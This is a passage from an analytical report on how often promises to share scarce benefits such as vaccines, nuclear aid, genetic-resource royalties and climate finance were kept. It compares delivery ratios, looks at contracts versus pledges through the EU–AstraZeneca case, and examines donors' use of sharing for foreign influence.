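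Article 12's 20 percent would not have helped with mpox, even with the agreement in force, because mpox was an international emergency but never a pandemic emergency. Developing countries therefore want guaranteed benefits during international emergencies too. The EU has partly accepted the idea, according to Health Policy Watch, which sees it as a possible area of compromise. The Ebola outbreak that began in central Africa in 2026 is also an international emergency but not a pandemic one, and no company owes WHO a share of any vaccine against it under the agreement.

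## How much of what was promised arrived, and how late

By July 2025 the United States had delivered about 9 percent of the mpox vaccine it had promised. COVAX delivered 45.5 percent of its target for 2021, and IAEA members paid 95 percent of their target for technical cooperation over ten years. Small decisions about what to count can double or halve a delivery ratio (the amount delivered by the promised date divided by the amount promised), so ranking the three promises by these figures would be a mistake.

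### Which promise to divide by

COVAX's 45.5 percent is the 910 million doses that de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng counted, divided by the target of 2 billion. COVAX also published supply forecasts, which it kept lowering. On 20 January, COVAX (2021) forecast 2.27 billion doses by December. The forecast was down to 1.9 billion by June, according to Nguyen (2021) in *What does COVAX's latest supply forecast tell us?*, and was 1.425 billion in September. The 910 million doses are 40 percent of the first forecast, 48 percent of the second and 64 percent of the third.

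The spread is just as wide for the 92 economies whose doses donors paid for. They received 833 million doses in 2021, which was 88 percent of COVAX's original plan for them. But in January, WHO's *COVAX Announces new agreement, plans for first deliveries* (2021) had promised them "at least 1.3 billion", and they received 64 percent of that. COVAX's forecast two days earlier had mentioned as many as 1.8 billion, of which they received 46 percent.

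COVAX's shortfall looked worst in the middle of the year, when it had delivered 105 million of the 640 million doses forecast by the end of June, or 16 percent (Verdict, 2021). Pushkaran and colleagues report 83 million, which would make it 13 percent. Verdict describes 480 million of the 640 million as covered by legally binding agreements, but COVAX's own notes show that its "signed" volumes include memoranda of understanding and statements of intent. Some shortfall was built into the forecast, because it recorded doses when they were due to leave the factory, before any delay in shipping or approval, and counted each dose of a single-shot vaccine twice.

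The 2 billion target is the fairest of these denominators. It was public and had a date, and WHO repeated it before India halted exports. The September forecast is less fair because it already allowed for most of the failure that the ratio is supposed to measure.

Even so, the 45.5 percent figure measures the overall result of COVAX's plan, which depended on several governments and manufacturers. Each of them has to be judged against its own pledge.

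### What counts as delivered

President Biden promised to ship 80 million COVID-19 doses abroad by the end of June 2021. On 21 June, nine days before the deadline, the White House announced where all 80 million would go. Miller (2021) reported that fewer than 10 million, less than 13 percent of the total, had shipped.

The swine flu figures have the same problem. By 2 August 2010 WHO had delivered 60.5 million doses, which was 30 percent of what donors had pledged but 49 percent of what they had signed agreements for. The final total of 78 million raises those figures to 39 and 64 percent. GlaxoSmithKline pledged 50 million doses in May 2009 but did not sign its agreement until 10 November, according to WHO's *A/H1N1 Arepanrix Vaccine* (2009). That notice puts the combined pledge of GlaxoSmithKline and Sanofi Pasteur at 150 million doses, while other reports put it at 120 million, so the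 amount promised is also uncertain.

Poor countries refused about 100 million COVID-19 doses offered to them in December 2021, mostly because the vaccine would soon expire, according to Euronews' *Poor countries refuse 100 million COVID-19 vaccine doses set to expire* (2022). *Poorer nations dump millions of close-to-expiry COVID-19 vaccines* reports that several countries had refused some of the same doses, and that UNICEF believed 15.5 million of the refused doses had been destroyed.

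The cut-off date matters at least as much. If the count runs to the end of 2023, COVAX delivered 99 percent of the 2 billion doses it promised.

Gavi says COVAX supplied 74 percent of the doses in low-income countries. A report Gavi published credits those vaccines with three-quarters of the deaths averted there, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX vaccines helped avert 2.7 million COVID deaths*. Both figures include doses that would have arrived without COVAX. This is the hardest factor to adjust for because nobody can observe how many such doses there were, so the comparison below leaves the adjustment out.

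### Counting lateness

An ordinary delivery ratio counts a dose that arrives in January the same as one that arrives on 31 December, although the delay matters to patients. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* modelled 20 poorer countries and found that the same number of doses, delivered as early as in rich countries, would have prevented between 6 and 50 percent of their deaths.

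One way to include timing is to add up the running total at the end of every month:

*T* = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ) / (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ)

Here *D*₁ is everything delivered by the end of the first month, *D*₂ everything delivered by the end of the second, and so on. The *P*s are the totals promised for delivery by the same dates. The earlier a dose arrives, the more of the running totals it appears in, down to one for a dose that arrives in the last month.

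Suppose two donors each promise a million doses a month for a year. The first keeps to the schedule, so its running totals, in millions, are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12, which add up to 78. The second sends nothing until the last month and then delivers all 12 million, so its running totals add up to 12. Both have a delivery ratio of 100 percent, but the second donor's time-weighted ratio is 12/78, or 15 percent.

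COVAX's January forecast gives a monthly schedule, so deliveries can be roughly scored for timing as well as quantity. Deliveries stood at 38 million doses at the end of March, according to *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*, then at 105 million in June and 910 million in December. Medical Xpress' *COVAX cuts global COVID vaccine supply estimates by a quarter* (2021) gives 245 million for early September. Joining these points with straight lines gives a time-weighted ratio of delivered to forecast doses of about 32 percent, compared with 40 percent for the year-end totals. The true figure is probably lower, because deliveries accelerated sharply in the last weeks of the year and the straight lines overstate how many doses had arrived before then.

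The measure gives every month equal weight, although doses help most when they arrive just before a wave of infection. It also needs a schedule, but most donors promise only a total. A donor that has promised 100 million doses "by next summer" can't be counted as late before then, which may be one reason donors like such promises.

### The cases side by side

A dash marks a cell that can't be filled.

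| Promise | Legal form | Pressure | Delivery ratio | Delay | Condition on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool of nuclear material, 1953 | Speech | None clear; few countries asked | — | Never set up as proposed | — |
| IAEA technical cooperation, 2015–2024 | Voluntary shares of an agreed target | Donors' budgets | 95% of the money; — for the help itself | Projects often late | Varies; some pilots never spread |
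| Fuel for Tarapur, 1963 | Binding agreement | Security fear | — | Two years for the shipments disputed in 1980, longer for one | Usable |
| IAEA uranium bank, 2010 | Board decision, paid for in advance | None yet | — | Nine years to stock | Unused |
| Swine flu vaccine, 2009 | Pledges, then signed agreements | Shortage | 39% of pledges, 64% of signed amounts | First doses after seven months | Usable, but after the first peak |
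| Companies' yearly payments to WHO, since 2012 | Charge under the influenza framework | Slight | 97% | — | Cash |
| Pandemic influenza vaccine for WHO | Binding contracts | None yet | — | — | — |
| Shares of income from genetic resources | Binding contracts | Lost profit | — | Often a decade or more | Advance fees useful, royalties rare |
| Cali Fund, 2025 | Voluntary | Lost profit | — | — | $7,085 in cash |
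| COVAX, 2 billion doses in 2021 | Public target, partly backed by contracts | Shortage | 45.5% | Two years | Two-thirds of donated doses within three months of expiry |
| American COVID-19 donations | Pledge | Shortage | 43% by end of 2021 | Some not due until mid-2022 | Mostly new doses |
| American mpox vaccine, 2024 | Pledge | Change of government | 9% by July 2025 | — | Most of the remainder too close to expiry to ship |

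The swine flu and mpox pledges had no delivery date, so their ratios use the latest totals, which make the donors look better than a strict ratio would. Tarapur has no ratio because the United States promised whatever fuel the station needed, up to a ceiling. The Pandemic Agreement is missing because it has not taken effect.

For technical cooperation, the share delivered can be measured only in money. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised "the fullest possible exchange", which sets no amount to compare delivery with, and a radiotherapy course in one country can't be added to a tsetse fly project in another. Even the share of money delivered would be far lower if measured against the whole programme rather than the target members set for themselves.

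The Nagoya contracts don't yield a useful ratio of benefits delivered to benefits promised. A company that promises a share of sales but never sells a resulting product, like Merck in Costa Rica, owes no royalties, so its ratio is undefined. Where a product did succeed, the payments are usually confidential. A ratio calculated from the few published contracts would mostly reflect which drugs happened to work.

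### Why so many gifts were leftovers

Donors gave away much of their vaccine late, close to expiry, or in a brand their own citizens no longer wanted. One explanation, which doesn't assume that anyone lied, is that donors kept each dose until they had more to gain from giving it away than from keeping it at home.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government values the next dose at $200 while its elderly are waiting, $50 while younger adults are waiting, and $2 once everyone who wants a dose has had one. Giving the dose away is worth $20 to it in goodwill and protection from imported infection. The government will release nothing for months, until domestic demand is met, and then nearly everything at once. If criticism or a penalty for keeping doses raised the $20 to $60, it would start sharing as soon as its elderly had been vaccinated, though the total it gave away might hardly change.

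The account also implies that a holder first gives away what it values least, as an AI developer would if it shared its older models but kept the newest.

De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng found that substantial deliveries of donated COVID-19 vaccine began only in the second half of 2021, when donors had largely met their own adults' demand for two doses. In October and November, poor countries refused 15 million doses from the EU. Three-quarters of these were AstraZeneca vaccine that would have arrived with less than ten weeks of shelf life. Verdict reported that rich countries had received 92 percent of the Pfizer vaccine they ordered through COVAX, while low-income countries had received 16 percent of theirs. These figures cover orders rather than donations, so they are evidence about who got the preferred vaccine and only indirectly about what donors gave.

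Waiting may not have served the donors' own interests. Shivam, Weitz and Wardi (2022), in *Vaccine stockpile sharing for selfish objectives*, modelled two countries of 10 million people, one with vaccine for 7 million and the other with none. The holder aims only to minimize deaths among its own people and can make one gift, before vaccination starts. If it can vaccinate half its population in six months and infections cross the border easily, its best choice is to give away 38 percent of its stock. Deaths at home then fall by about half, and deaths in the other country by about 90 percent. If infections hardly ever cross, it should keep everything. But because stored doses protect nobody, a holder that needs more than a year to vaccinate 70 percent of its people should always give some away.

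The United States took about a year to fully vaccinate 67 percent of its population, which puts it in the range where sharing from the start is best in the model. The model probably overstates the incentive to share, since it has only one donor. With thirty donors, each would gain from the others' gifts and could hope to avoid giving. Voters also matter, and Shivam and colleagues cite a survey in which most Americans wanted to donate 10 percent of the stockpile or less.

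*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* simulated 152 countries under several policies, including one in which donors shared doses as soon as they had offered two to everyone over 65. It found that more sharing could have substantially reduced deaths in poorer countries, with limited increases in deaths in some donor countries, provided that the most vulnerable people everywhere were still vaccinated promptly.

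Several cases don't fit. India and China began donating domestically made vaccine in January 2021, according to Duke Global Health Innovation Center's *Weekly COVID Vaccine Research Update* (2021), when both were far from finished vaccinating their own people. They presumably valued the goodwill at far more than $20 a dose. India's export halt two months later does fit, because a deadly wave had made each dose much more valuable there. The United States stockpiled AstraZeneca vaccine that its regulator had never approved for use, so the doses had almost no immediate value at home. It may have kept them in case of approval, but a holder that keeps everything it might conceivably need never has a surplus. The United States also placed a large order of Pfizer vaccine for COVAX rather than donating a surplus, though it announced the order as demand at home was levelling off and kept the legal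 power to redirect the doses.

The account explains less about benefits other than vaccines. The United States had plenty of reactor fuel in 1980 and still nearly withheld India's, because opponents objected to India having it. Money doesn't expire or lose its value to the company that holds it, so the account correctly predicts that almost no company will pay into the Cali Fund voluntarily. But it would also predict that almost no government will pay voluntarily into the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund, and governments pay nearly their full shares every year.

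### How well donors keep promises of money

Foreign aid has a longer record. *Promises kept, promises broken* (2013) found that, on average, donors met almost all their commitments within two years, and most of them immediately. But infrastructure money had very long lags, and in some sectors donors seemed unlikely ever to pay in full. *Analysis of Deviations and Delays in Aid Disbursements*, which covers 22 donors from 1970 to 2000, found that donors paid out a larger share of their pledges when more of their aid had to be spent on their own suppliers. We would expect this if delivery depends on its net cost to the holder.

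Summit promises did much worse. At Gleneagles in 2005, rich countries envisaged raising yearly aid to Africa by $25 billion by 2010. Africa was likely to get about $12 billion of that, or 48 percent, according to an OECD review reported in *Broken promises* (2010). Most donors were on course to keep their promises, and a few large ones caused most of the shortfall.

The two results are compatible because they measure promises made at different stages. Donors usually record a commitment once they have a particular project and recipient in mind, but at Gleneagles they promised money from budgets that future parliaments had yet to vote on. A vaccine pledge made before the vaccine exists is closer to the Gleneagles promise. Compared with the Gleneagles figure of 48 percent, 39 percent for swine flu and 45.5 percent for COVAX are unremarkable, although the comparison is loose because the Gleneagles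 figure is a share of an aid increase.

In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020. They first did so in 2022, two years late, according to Weise's *Rich countries meet climate aid goal* (2026). How to count this money is fiercely disputed. The total for 2024 was $136.7 billion, including $101.6 billion of public money and $30.5 billion of private investment that public funds had helped to attract, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026).

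Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion* puts the value of the same year's finance at $33 billion to $45 billion. This estimate is lower mainly because Oxfam counts loans differently. If a government lends $100 million at a low interest rate, the official total rises by $100 million, even though the borrower has to pay the money back. Oxfam counts only the "grant equivalent", which is the size of a gift that would be worth as much to the borrower as the low rate. For this loan, that might be $30 million (an invented figure). The delivery ratio for 2024 is 137 percent on the official count, 102 percent for public money alone, and between 33 and 45 percent on Oxfam's count.

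The official count is closer to the wording of the 2009 promise, which allowed for private money and did not say how to value a loan. Oxfam's figure better measures what donors gave up, and so how much pressure the promise withstood. *Climate Finance Short Changed 2026 Update* (2026) warns that counting loans at full value encourages governments to lend where a grant would help more. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* complains that the recent success came from private money and development banks, with no increase in governments' direct contributions. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, about 7 percent of the total and less than in 2022, according to OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

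The OECD, whose members include most of the donors, keeps the official count. A commentary from the Center for Global Development objected to the same arrangement for aid, noting that donors had missed 12 of 13 targets and that an independent watchdog would have reported this with more outrage. The figures also arrive late. The climate pledge ran until 2025, and the OECD does not expect to have that year's data before 2027.

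## Whether binding contracts hold better than political pledges

IAEA members paid 95 percent of a voluntary target, while binding contracts over plants and microbes have produced hardly any royalties. This comparison can't show whether legal form matters, because most of the plants and microbes never led to a product that earned money. A supply contract that falls due during a severe shortage is a better test. The European Union had such a contract with the vaccine maker AstraZeneca in 2021 and took the company to court.

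### Who can enforce what

| Form | Example | Who can enforce it | Where | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or pledge | Swine flu vaccine, 2009 | In practice, nobody | — | — |
| Voluntary target | IAEA Technical Cooperation Fund | Nobody, but published figures expose non-payers | IAEA meetings | Yearly |
| Treaty duty | Article IV of the NPT | Another party | International Court of Justice, if both states accept its jurisdiction | Years |
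| Contract with a company | EU and AstraZeneca, 2020 | The buyer | The court or arbitrators the contract names | Weeks or months for an emergency order, often years for a full ruling |
| Prepaid goods held by a third party | IAEA uranium bank | The IAEA, by releasing the fuel | The store in Kazakhstan | As long as approval and transport take |

A state's public statements can occasionally bind it legally. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had obliged itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere by publicly saying it would. But the court read France's statements as unconditional, whereas the American offer of vaccine "as vaccine supplies become available" was conditional.

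Treaty duties are firmer than political pledges, but states seldom agree to be sued over them. The usual remedy is to stop keeping one's own side of the bargain, as India threatened to do over Tarapur, but this helps only a country that has something to withhold.

A company that signs a supply contract normally accepts a court or arbitrator in advance, so the buyer can bring a claim without further consent. Anyone outside the contract generally has no such right; a country that supplied a virus, for example, has no claim under the SMTA2 between WHO and a vaccine maker.

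### A promise to try

The European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020) with AstraZeneca covered 300 million doses at no profit to the company. AstraZeneca promised only its "Best Reasonable Efforts" to deliver them, meaning the effort a company of similar size and resources would make, given the urgent need for a vaccine. The schedule ran from December 2020 to June 2021, according to Fortune (2021).

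A clause like this was reasonable in August 2020, when nobody knew whether the vaccine worked or how much of it a factory could produce. Belgian law, which governed the contract, distinguishes a promise to achieve a result from a promise to try. If the seller promised only to try, the buyer has to prove that the seller did not try as hard as a reasonable company would have. The EU accepted even softer wording from the German developer CureVac, whose commitments to other customers could excuse a delay.

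In January 2021 AstraZeneca announced that it would fall short on deliveries to the EU. It eventually cut its target for the end of June from 300 million doses to 100 million (Cyprus Mail, 2021). The company blamed production problems, but Britain's priority also mattered. AstraZeneca's lawyer said that a May 2020 agreement with the British government and Oxford University gave Britain priority for 100 million doses, according to DW's *EU seeks fines for AstraZeneca over COVID vaccine delays*. Yet AstraZeneca had assured the EU in their contract that it had no conflicting obligations.

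### What the Brussels court ordered

The Commission opened the contract's dispute procedure on 19 March and sued in Brussels in April for an emergency order. It later filed a second lawsuit to get a full ruling. The judge issued the emergency order on 18 June, thirteen weeks after the dispute procedure began. That is quick for litigation, but the delivery schedule had only twelve days left.

The judge found that AstraZeneca had intentionally kept an Oxford plant's output for Britain, although the contract listed that plant, which yielded twice as much as the others. She ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses by 27 September, in three instalments, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose. The Commission had asked for 90 million by the end of June, according to the European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021).

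The €10 penalty was steep for a vaccine that cost the EU about €1.78 a dose, a price a Belgian minister had published by mistake, but it could apply to fewer than 10 million doses. The order counted everything delivered since the end of March, and AstraZeneca had already supplied more than 40 million of the 50 million doses required. It had three months to deliver the rest and was risking less than €100 million. By the end of June it had delivered about 100 million doses in all, some 20 million more than the court required by late September, so the order probably did not get anyone vaccinated sooner.

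Both sides claimed to have won. AstraZeneca stressed that the court had given the EU no priority over other customers, in a statement carried by American Pharmaceutical Review, *AstraZeneca Welcomes Court Ruling on Supply of COVID-19 Vaccine to Europe*. The Commission stressed the finding of intentional breach and said the company would now have to use the British plant for EU orders, a requirement that could have mattered a good deal if the shortage had lasted.

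The two sides settled on 3 September 2021, before any court had ruled on the full claim, so the finding of breach remained provisional. AstraZeneca firmly committed to deliver the remaining 200 million doses by the end of March 2022 and to pay capped rebates if it was late again. By the time they settled, 70 percent of EU adults were fully vaccinated. The EU planned to give away at least 200 million doses through COVAX, according to the European Commission's *Daily News 03 / 09 / 2021* (2021). AstraZeneca thus accepted firm deadlines only once the EU no longer urgently needed the doses.

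The contract still gave the EU more than a pledge would have. AstraZeneca was still obliged to supply all 300 million doses after the worst of the shortage, whereas donors who had pledged swine flu vaccine faced no claim once that pandemic faded. But the EU got only a third of its doses by the agreed date, a smaller share than COVAX's 45.5 percent, although COVAX's deadline was six months later.

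Secrecy made it harder to judge how well other companies had kept their promises to the EU. In July 2024, three years after the shortage, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had given the public too little access to its vaccine contracts (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Commission did not give the public sufficiently wide access*, 2024). The Commission had blacked out definitions of "best reasonable efforts" and terms for donating or reselling doses abroad (JURIST, *EU court orders increased transparency in COVID-19 vaccine contracts*, 2024).

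### Six days to stop a shipment

The EU was a frustrated buyer in that dispute, but it also controlled exports from every vaccine factory on its territory. From 30 January 2021, companies needed a permit to ship COVID-19 vaccines to many countries outside the bloc. On 24 February, AstraZeneca asked Italy for permission to send 250,700 doses to Australia. Italy proposed refusing two days later, the Commission agreed, and the company learned of the refusal on 2 March.

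The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Request for authorisation to export COVID-19 vaccines filed by AstraZeneca* lists three reasons for stopping the shipment to Australia: Australia was not a "vulnerable" country, the EU was short of vaccine while AstraZeneca was behind on its deliveries, and the shipment was large compared with what Italy had received. Stopping the shipment took six days, while the EU's emergency order took thirteen weeks.

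Australia said that losing one shipment would not badly affect its rollout, according to BBC's *Covid*. CSL, the company that had served Australia first in 2009, was also weeks away from supplying the same vaccine from a factory in Melbourne.

That refusal was the only one through mid-October. By then EU governments had approved more than 2,700 requests covering 832 million doses, according to *EU continues to play leading role in delivering vaccines to the world*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Companies may have held back some requests because they expected a refusal. Still, the EU allowed far too many exports for its permit system to count as a disguised ban. It was a much more reliable host for vaccine production than India, which halted the Serum Institute's exports that spring.

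### Priority orders in the United States

The United States had a less visible way to put itself first. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, the government can give an order a "priority rating", and the company must fill it before its ordinary orders. Bown (2022), in *COVID-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, explains that a vaccine maker must pass the rating on to its suppliers, who must pass it on to theirs, and that none of them may charge more for a rated order. Refusing to comply can lead to fines or jail.

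If a company has to break another contract to fill a priority order, that customer cannot get damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New COVID-19 Defense Production Act (DPA) Actions* (2021). In December 2020, for example, the contractor Catalent had to drop its work for Horizon, which made a drug for thyroid eye disease, to make room for COVID-19 vaccine. Bown notes that nobody knows how many other contracts companies broke this way. Most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it, but the clause barring damages has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

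Foreign vaccine makers also depended on American bags, filters and other supplies, and they had to wait while suppliers filled priority orders first. Marketplace (2021) described the effect as a block on exports, and the head of the Serum Institute called it an embargo. Bown rejects the charge of an export ban as factually wrong, blames the shortages themselves, and points to evidence that American supplies still reached Indian manufacturers. He is right that there was no ban, but a factory that has to wait months for a filter loses much the same output as it would under one. In June 2021, partly because of the complaints, the United States removed the priority ratings of three vaccine developers whose products it was not using.

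The act covers much more than medicine. In February 2026 it featured in a Pentagon ultimatum to the AI company Anthropic (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026).

A company therefore needs the consent of the government where it makes its goods to keep a promise to foreign buyers. It can reduce that dependence by producing in several countries. Bown thinks uncertainty over when American plants could export encouraged vaccine makers to build separate supply chains elsewhere. By the end of 2021, European plants had made more than 2.5 billion doses of the main Western vaccines, and American plants 1 billion.

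A company's home government may be able to divert supplies even from the company's foreign plants. The Congressional Research Service thinks that powers under the Defense Production Act probably don't apply outside the United States. Yet in April 2020 the Trump administration invoked the act to make the American company 3M send 167 million respirators from its Chinese factories to the United States.

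### Would the signers have delivered anyway?

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 holders of a scarce benefit promise to share it. Fifty expect to lose little by sharing, and 90 percent of them will deliver whether they sign a contract or make a pledge. The other fifty expect to lose a lot, and 30 percent of them will deliver either way. If the first group signs contracts and the second makes only pledges, contracts will have a 90 percent delivery rate and pledges a 30 percent rate, even though the contracts changed nobody's behaviour.

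George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had concluded that enforcement matters little, because states comply with most treaties even though penalties are rare. Downs and his co-authors replied that most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. A treaty that requires a large change creates a greater temptation to cheat, so it needs heavier penalties. In the rule *C* < *L* + *R* + *F*, a demanding promise has a high *C*, so *L* + *R* + *F* must be higher too.

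Much of the later debate concerned Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that these countries were less likely than others to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the Fund had encouraged countries to accept Article VIII when they were already able to comply, and that much of the apparent effect disappeared once she accounted for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had accepted it with similar countries that had not, and still found an effect.

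In 2009, Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren studied countries where a government less favourable to open markets had replaced the one that signed a commitment to allow payments abroad. They found that the commitment still restrained the new government. This is better evidence that a promise can bind, because the new government had not chosen to make it. But allowing such payments is a much smaller sacrifice than exporting vaccine during a deadly wave.

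Selection can also make contracts look less reliable than they are. Buyers insist on binding terms when they distrust the seller or expect a shortage, so contracts may cover some of the hardest promises to keep. And holders can sign binding contracts that require little of them. AstraZeneca promised only to try to supply doses, and some influenza vaccine makers obtained broad force majeure clauses. A study that only counted signed contracts would class these as strong commitments.

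Comparing different promises by the same holder gives no clear evidence that making a promise legally binding speeds up delivery in a shortage. The United States and China have paid their compulsory IAEA dues late while paying almost all of their voluntary shares. Swine flu vaccine deliveries reached 64 percent of the doses in signed agreements and 39 percent of those pledged, but donors signed later, when they had a better idea of what they could spare. AstraZeneca had binding contracts with both Britain and the EU for the same vaccine, and it served Britain first. The terms of the contract and the location of the factory seem to matter more than whether the promise is binding.

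### What protected buyers in a shortage

Britain's priority at AstraZeneca is the clearest test of whether a place in the queue holds. The EU had ordered three times as many doses as Britain's priority covered, but Britain still got the Oxford plant's output first. A holder can also give its place away. According to Bown, American officials said in November 2021 that they had let the African Union take the United States' place in Moderna's queue. The holder gives up little by sharing this way, because it still gets its doses, only later. However, a good place in the queue does not protect its holder from the host government, as Horizon's lost slot at Catalent shows.

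Prepayment can create supply that would not otherwise exist, but it does not stop a government from keeping that supply at home. Gavi had paid the Serum Institute half the price in advance and still lost its place in the queue when India halted exports. The United States funded Moderna's vaccine before it was approved but agreed to pay Pfizer only on delivery. By the end of February 2021, the country had received 55 million doses from Moderna and 48 million from Pfizer. Early money was probably essential for Moderna, which had never manufactured a product commercially, while Pfizer could use its own plants.

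Location had a stronger effect than contracts. The doses in Italy stayed in Europe, and most of the Serum Institute's output stayed in India, although foreign buyers had contracts for both. Storing goods outside the holder's territory avoids this problem, and the uranium bank in Kazakhstan is based on that idea. The bank is untested, since no country has yet drawn on it in a crisis. Nobody can stockpile a vaccine against a virus that has not appeared, so the nearest equivalent for new vaccines is a factory in the buyer's own country, such as CSL's in Melbourne.

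The evidence is strongest for buying from several suppliers. The EU was about 200 million AstraZeneca doses short at the end of June 2021, but it still vaccinated most of its adults by September because it had also bought other vaccines. Euronews (2021) lists the main alternatives as Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna, and Johnson & Johnson. COVAX had relied on the Serum Institute for most of its early supply and could not replace that supply in time. Poorer buyers can rarely afford several contracts unless they pool their orders.

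Those suppliers must also be independent of one another. The United States had separate contracts for the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines, but a single Emergent BioSolutions plant made the active ingredient for both. Poor manufacturing practices forced the plant to close for four months in 2021, and about 300 million doses of the two vaccines were lost to contamination or expiry.

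## Sharing as a tool of foreign influence

A country that can't afford contracts with several suppliers depends more on gifts, and the donor decides who gets them. Donors have often favoured allies, neighbours and countries they hoped to win over. This makes some promises more believable, because the donor gains by keeping them, but only while it wants the recipient's friendship.

### Reactors for friends

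In January 1955, thirteen months after Eisenhower's speech to the UN, the Soviet Union offered research reactors and training to the communist governments of China, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and East Germany. That June, Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of research reactors for "free nations". The two powers also competed for countries in neither camp, and the Soviet Union supplied reactors to Egypt and Yugoslavia.

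Iraq turned to a new donor of nuclear aid when it switched sides in the Cold War. In 1957 it hosted a nuclear training centre for the Baghdad Pact, an anti-Soviet alliance that included Britain, Turkey, Iran and Pakistan. Army officers overthrew Iraq's king the next year, and the new government left the pact. The remaining members moved the centre to Tehran. In 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to build Iraq a research reactor.

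In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann tested whether such cases were typical. He collected more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and compared the pairs of governments that signed with those that didn't. Suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and democratic suppliers also favoured other democracies. He found very little support for the rival explanation that suppliers were following non-proliferation norms. Fuhrmann generally expects suppliers to direct exports towards countries where the trade will improve the supplier's security and away from countries where it will harm it.

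Kroenig found something similar for the most sensitive help, such as enrichment technology. The supplier's strategic position best predicted whether it would share, and his data did not support economic motives as an explanation.

Fuhrmann's result has limits. He counts signed agreements, which are only an early stage of sharing, and a framework deal that produced nothing counts as much as one that produced a reactor. Allies also trade more and trust each other more, so some governments may have signed with allies because the deals were easier to make, not to gain influence. *Atomic Assistance* also lists favourable access to oil among suppliers' aims, and its cases include French, Italian and Brazilian nuclear exports to Iraq between 1975 and 1981. Still, the broad pattern fits the history of India, which regained access to nuclear trade when the United States wanted a partner against China.

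### Where the donated vaccine went

Donors gave away 776 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, according to de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng's count. They sent 30 percent of these, about 233 million, directly to countries they had chosen. China gave 12 percent of all donated doses, none of them through COVAX, so it accounts for about two-fifths of the direct gifts.

India and Russia also gave nothing through COVAX. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng report that Russia's top three recipients were its allies Belarus, Syria and Kyrgyzstan. Myanmar and Bangladesh were among the top three for both China and India, which compete for influence in the region.

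Some European donors gave doses directly to their former colonies. Portugal sent 36 percent of its donations directly to Angola, Mozambique, Guinea-Bissau, Cabo Verde, and São Tomé and Príncipe. The Netherlands gave 5.6 million doses directly before it began using COVAX in late November, and Indonesia and Suriname were among its main recipients. Japan paid more than $1 billion into COVAX's fund for poorer countries but gave most of its doses directly to South-East Asia.

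A gift to a neighbour or a former colony is weak evidence of a bid for influence, because shared languages and family ties also make people care more about some countries than others. Holzer, Manríquez Roa and colleagues (2022) argue in *Charity or empowerment?* that many governments used direct vaccine donations to secure their geopolitical position, with China favouring countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme and Russia favouring those willing to buy its Sputnik V vaccine. The Russian example is stronger evidence than the Chinese one, because about 140 countries had joined the Belt and Road by then, including most of the developing world. Even a donor choosing poor countries at random would mostly have chosen members.

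Russia shared manufacturing knowledge as well as doses. It licensed Sputnik V to 34 companies abroad, and its scientists visited foreign plants to teach the manufacturing process. This enlarged the market for a Russian product, but a country that has learned to make a vaccine keeps that skill even if relations with Russia worsen.

### Gratitude and votes

Supplying vaccines seems to have improved opinions of the countries that did it. Elena Barham and colleagues surveyed people in six Latin American countries for *Vaccine Diplomacy* (2023). People trusted a foreign government more after getting a vaccine they believed its country had developed, and after learning how many doses that country had supplied. Latin American governments had bought most of these doses, so a country apparently didn't have to donate vaccines to gain trust.

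The effect may not carry over to other kinds of help. *Foreign Aid and Soft Power* (2022), by Robert Blair, Robert Marty and Philip Roessler, examines aid projects in 38 African countries. American aid appeared to increase local support for the United States, while Chinese aid did not increase support for China and may have reduced it.

Effects on what governments do are much harder to establish. Nicaragua switched its recognition from Taiwan to Beijing on 9 December 2021, and the first donated Chinese vaccines arrived three days later. The vaccines may have been a reward, but Nicaragua was also under American sanctions and looking for new allies. In March 2022, when the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion of Ukraine, Belarus and Syria voted with Russia and Kyrgyzstan abstained. Vaccines can hardly explain those votes, because Russian troops had invaded partly from Belarus, and Syria's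 government relied on the Russian air force to stay in power.

The best evidence measures how a country's vote affects the aid it gets, rather than how aid affects its vote. Ten of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council serve two-year terms. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rises by 59 percent when it takes one of these seats. The increase is larger in years when the council's votes matter more, and it disappears after the country leaves, so recipients could not treat it as a lasting commitment.

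### Health aid in exchange for samples

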